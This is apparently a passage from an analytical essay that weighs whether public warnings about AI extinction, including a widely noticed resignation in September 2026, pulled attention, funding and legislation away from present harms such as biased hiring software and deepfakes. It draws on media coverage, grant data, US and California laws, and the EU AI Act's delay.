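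The resignation reached a lot of people. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* reports that Coxon's post had more than 170 million views within about a week, and that the celebrity news site TMZ asked the actor Matt Damon about human extinction. *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026), written for a conservative media watchdog, reports that AI was the top story on all three networks' evening news in mid-September. Google searches for "will AI kill us all?" rose by more than 5,000% that month, according to Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?*, though a rise that steep usually starts from a very low number.

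None of these figures counts articles about present harms, so they can't show whether those harms lost coverage. A better test would count stories about harms such as deepfake fraud and biased hiring software in the weeks before and after 8 September. It would also need to account for other news at the time.

The order of events counts against citing this episode as proof of distraction. The break-ins received little coverage in July and August, before Coxon resigned, so his warning can't have caused the lack of attention. It probably made more people aware of them afterwards. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide to the different camps, goes straight from the resignation to the Hugging Face attack. Hall's Scientific American article, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, uses the resignation to report that security experts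 wanted tighter oversight because of incidents already on record.

Concern about present harms may also have helped the extinction warning spread. Other researchers had resigned over similar fears in 2024 and in February 2026 but attracted much less notice. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, suggests that events such as the Hugging Face attack had since made people more receptive. Fortune (2026) points to opposition to data centres, which polls first showed to be a majority view in early 2026. In a later survey, 77% of respondents worried that data centres would raise electricity prices. If these explanations are right, people who were already unhappy about AI's ordinary effects were more willing to listen to a warning about extinction.

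### Who gets the money

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates automated decision systems, makes a more serious case about money and influence. Müller and Spielkamp set out its position in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They take long-term risks seriously, but they object to *longtermism*, which they define as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today.

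Some critics of longtermism argue that work on present risks and work on future risks could in principle support each other, but that longtermist calculations prevent this because even a tiny chance of saving trillions of future lives outweighs any benefit to people alive now. In these calculations, a violation of someone's rights can never matter as much as those future lives, and it is also harder to express as a number. The critics add that such violations could themselves lead to disaster by weakening democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against a serious threat.

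This is a fair objection to anyone who reasons that way, but someone who accepts an estimate as high as Evan Hubinger's can rank extinction first without counting future generations.

Müller and Spielkamp also point to the movement's resources. Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. In 2022 its fellowship programme placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. These facts show that people worried about catastrophe had money and access, but not that the $336 million would otherwise have gone to work on biased algorithms, or that Heinrich neglected such work because of his adviser.

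Some evidence on grants comes from Grunewald's 2023 analysis of what happened after extinction warnings became prominent that spring. Swoboda and colleagues use this analysis in their reply to the distraction argument. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. The foundation's support for another research group concerned with present harms rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000.

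Grunewald also examined four other kinds of evidence:

- President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme risks. That November's AI Safety Summit in Britain did put extreme risks first, and three of its four discussions of risk concerned them.
- Google searches for most present harms and their critics showed no clear effect from interest in existential risk. Searches about copyright seemed to fall a little when that interest rose, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League seemed to increase.
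- Prominent critics of present AI gained Twitter followers at least as quickly during the warnings as before them.
- In environmental politics, attention to climate change does not seem to have stopped rich countries from reducing air pollution, though they might have done more without it.

Grunewald considered each piece of this evidence weak on its own. The search analysis is valid only if nothing except general interest in AI affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so they may have decided on the August 2023 awards before the warnings. The whole analysis covers less than a year, and critics of present AI might have received even more money if nobody had mentioned extinction. Still, the evidence makes a sudden collapse in their funding very unlikely.

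### Four ways the warnings might distract

Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into four claims. Talk about extinction supposedly increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet.

They think other causes explain most of this better. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives dominate policy discussions in many industries, and in tobacco and energy they usually played down the risks. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills against deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

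Their reply is strongest on causes and weaker on whether any attention was lost. They concede that some distraction is possible and that some choices involve a trade-off. For example, removing biased text from training data might do little to prevent a takeover. One of the co-authors also worked for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk and which Müller and Spielkamp name among the influential organisations they worry about. This affiliation does not make the reply wrong, but it is a reason to look at what legislators did after 2024.

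### What legislators did in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, American lawmakers acted on both kinds of risk. In May, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York adopted a law similar to SB 53 that December, which takes effect in January 2027.

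California's legislature passed its two laws in the same session, so work on catastrophic risk did not prevent it from acting on chatbots and suicide. But a count of laws can't show how much time legislators spent on each, which bills they abandoned, or whether anyone enforces the ones that passed.

A British example fits the distraction argument better. In February 2025, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and openly narrowed its work towards more severe risks, saying the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But in the same announcement, the government created a team to study criminal uses of AI that already cause harm, including fraud and child sexual abuse. It also left open whether other parts of the government would do more about bias.

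Warnings about extinction from AI got attention in Congress in September 2026. According to Zvi, Nate Soares said that a meeting with one representative in Washington grew until about six had come through asking urgent questions. BetaKit's *Are AI labs “gambling with our lives”?* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and others had introduced legislation to ban the development of superintelligent AI. But the House had just begun a seven-week recess, and any AI legislation was unlikely to pass before the new year, according to Understanding AI. The representatives could have spent their time with Soares on other issues, but not necessarily on the present harms of AI.

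### The European delay

The European Union's handling of its AI Act looks like a clear case of distraction from present harms. The act imposes duties such as testing, documentation and human oversight on "high-risk" systems, including those that help choose job applicants, grade students or decide who gets credit. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them until December 2027 for most such uses, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Yet the European Commission's power to enforce rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, took effect in August 2026 as planned. Those rules require the makers of the most capable models to assess very severe risks, including loss of control.

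A person wrongly rejected by hiring software has to wait for protection, while the rules on catastrophic risk are already enforceable. But the reasons for the delay matter more than this difference in timing. When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, the main reason it gave was that the technical standards companies needed for compliance were not ready. The rules for general-purpose models applied to far fewer companies, which could follow a code of practice that had been available since July 2025.

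Businesses had also lobbied for more time. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause on both the general-purpose and the high-risk rules. They objected to regulation they considered a burden, whichever risk it addressed.

Late standards and business pressure are enough to explain the delay, even if fear of extinction played no part. Evidence that officials had neglected the high-risk standards because they were busy with the general-purpose rules would support the distraction argument. The two sets of rules also don't divide neatly between present and future harms. The general-purpose rules cover copyright, a present concern, and the Act's bans on practices such as reading employees' emotions at work have applied since February 2025.

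The main obstacle to laws on present harms may therefore be general opposition to AI regulation. Texas Public Radio describes a political fund, Leading the Future, founded by the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports candidates who favour AI and campaigns against those who want to regulate it. The fund could oppose a candidate for wanting stricter rules on hiring software, even if that candidate never mentioned extinction.

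### Whether present harms crowd out preparation

One can also argue that a focus on present harms distracts from catastrophic risk. In 2023, a *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (2024) objects to such attempts to push existential risk aside in favour of immediate concerns. The editorial openly asked people to shift their attention from one risk to the other, whereas the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction had not.

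Newsom's veto in 2024 is some evidence that this can affect law. One of his reasons was that the bill focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as harmful. But he also feared that it would burden California's AI companies, so concern about other harms may have made little difference. He signed a different law on catastrophic risk a year later.

Pandemics provide better evidence that governments can neglect preparation. Since the swine flu outbreak of 2009, at least 11 high-level panels have recommended ways to prepare for the next pandemic, but governments never carried out most of their advice. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that voters reward spending on relief but not on preparedness. A government can expect some gratitude for compensating the victims of an AI fraud, but it may get none for preventing a disaster, because nobody can see what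 it prevented.

That gives people who fear catastrophe a reason to speak loudly, but it doesn't show that louder warnings lead to better preparation. The Noema essay that called extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely also said that discussing it could draw attention to AI safety, but that such an emotive subject might backfire. If the disaster doesn't arrive by the date people remember, they may take the next warning less seriously, even if it is about a harm that is already happening.
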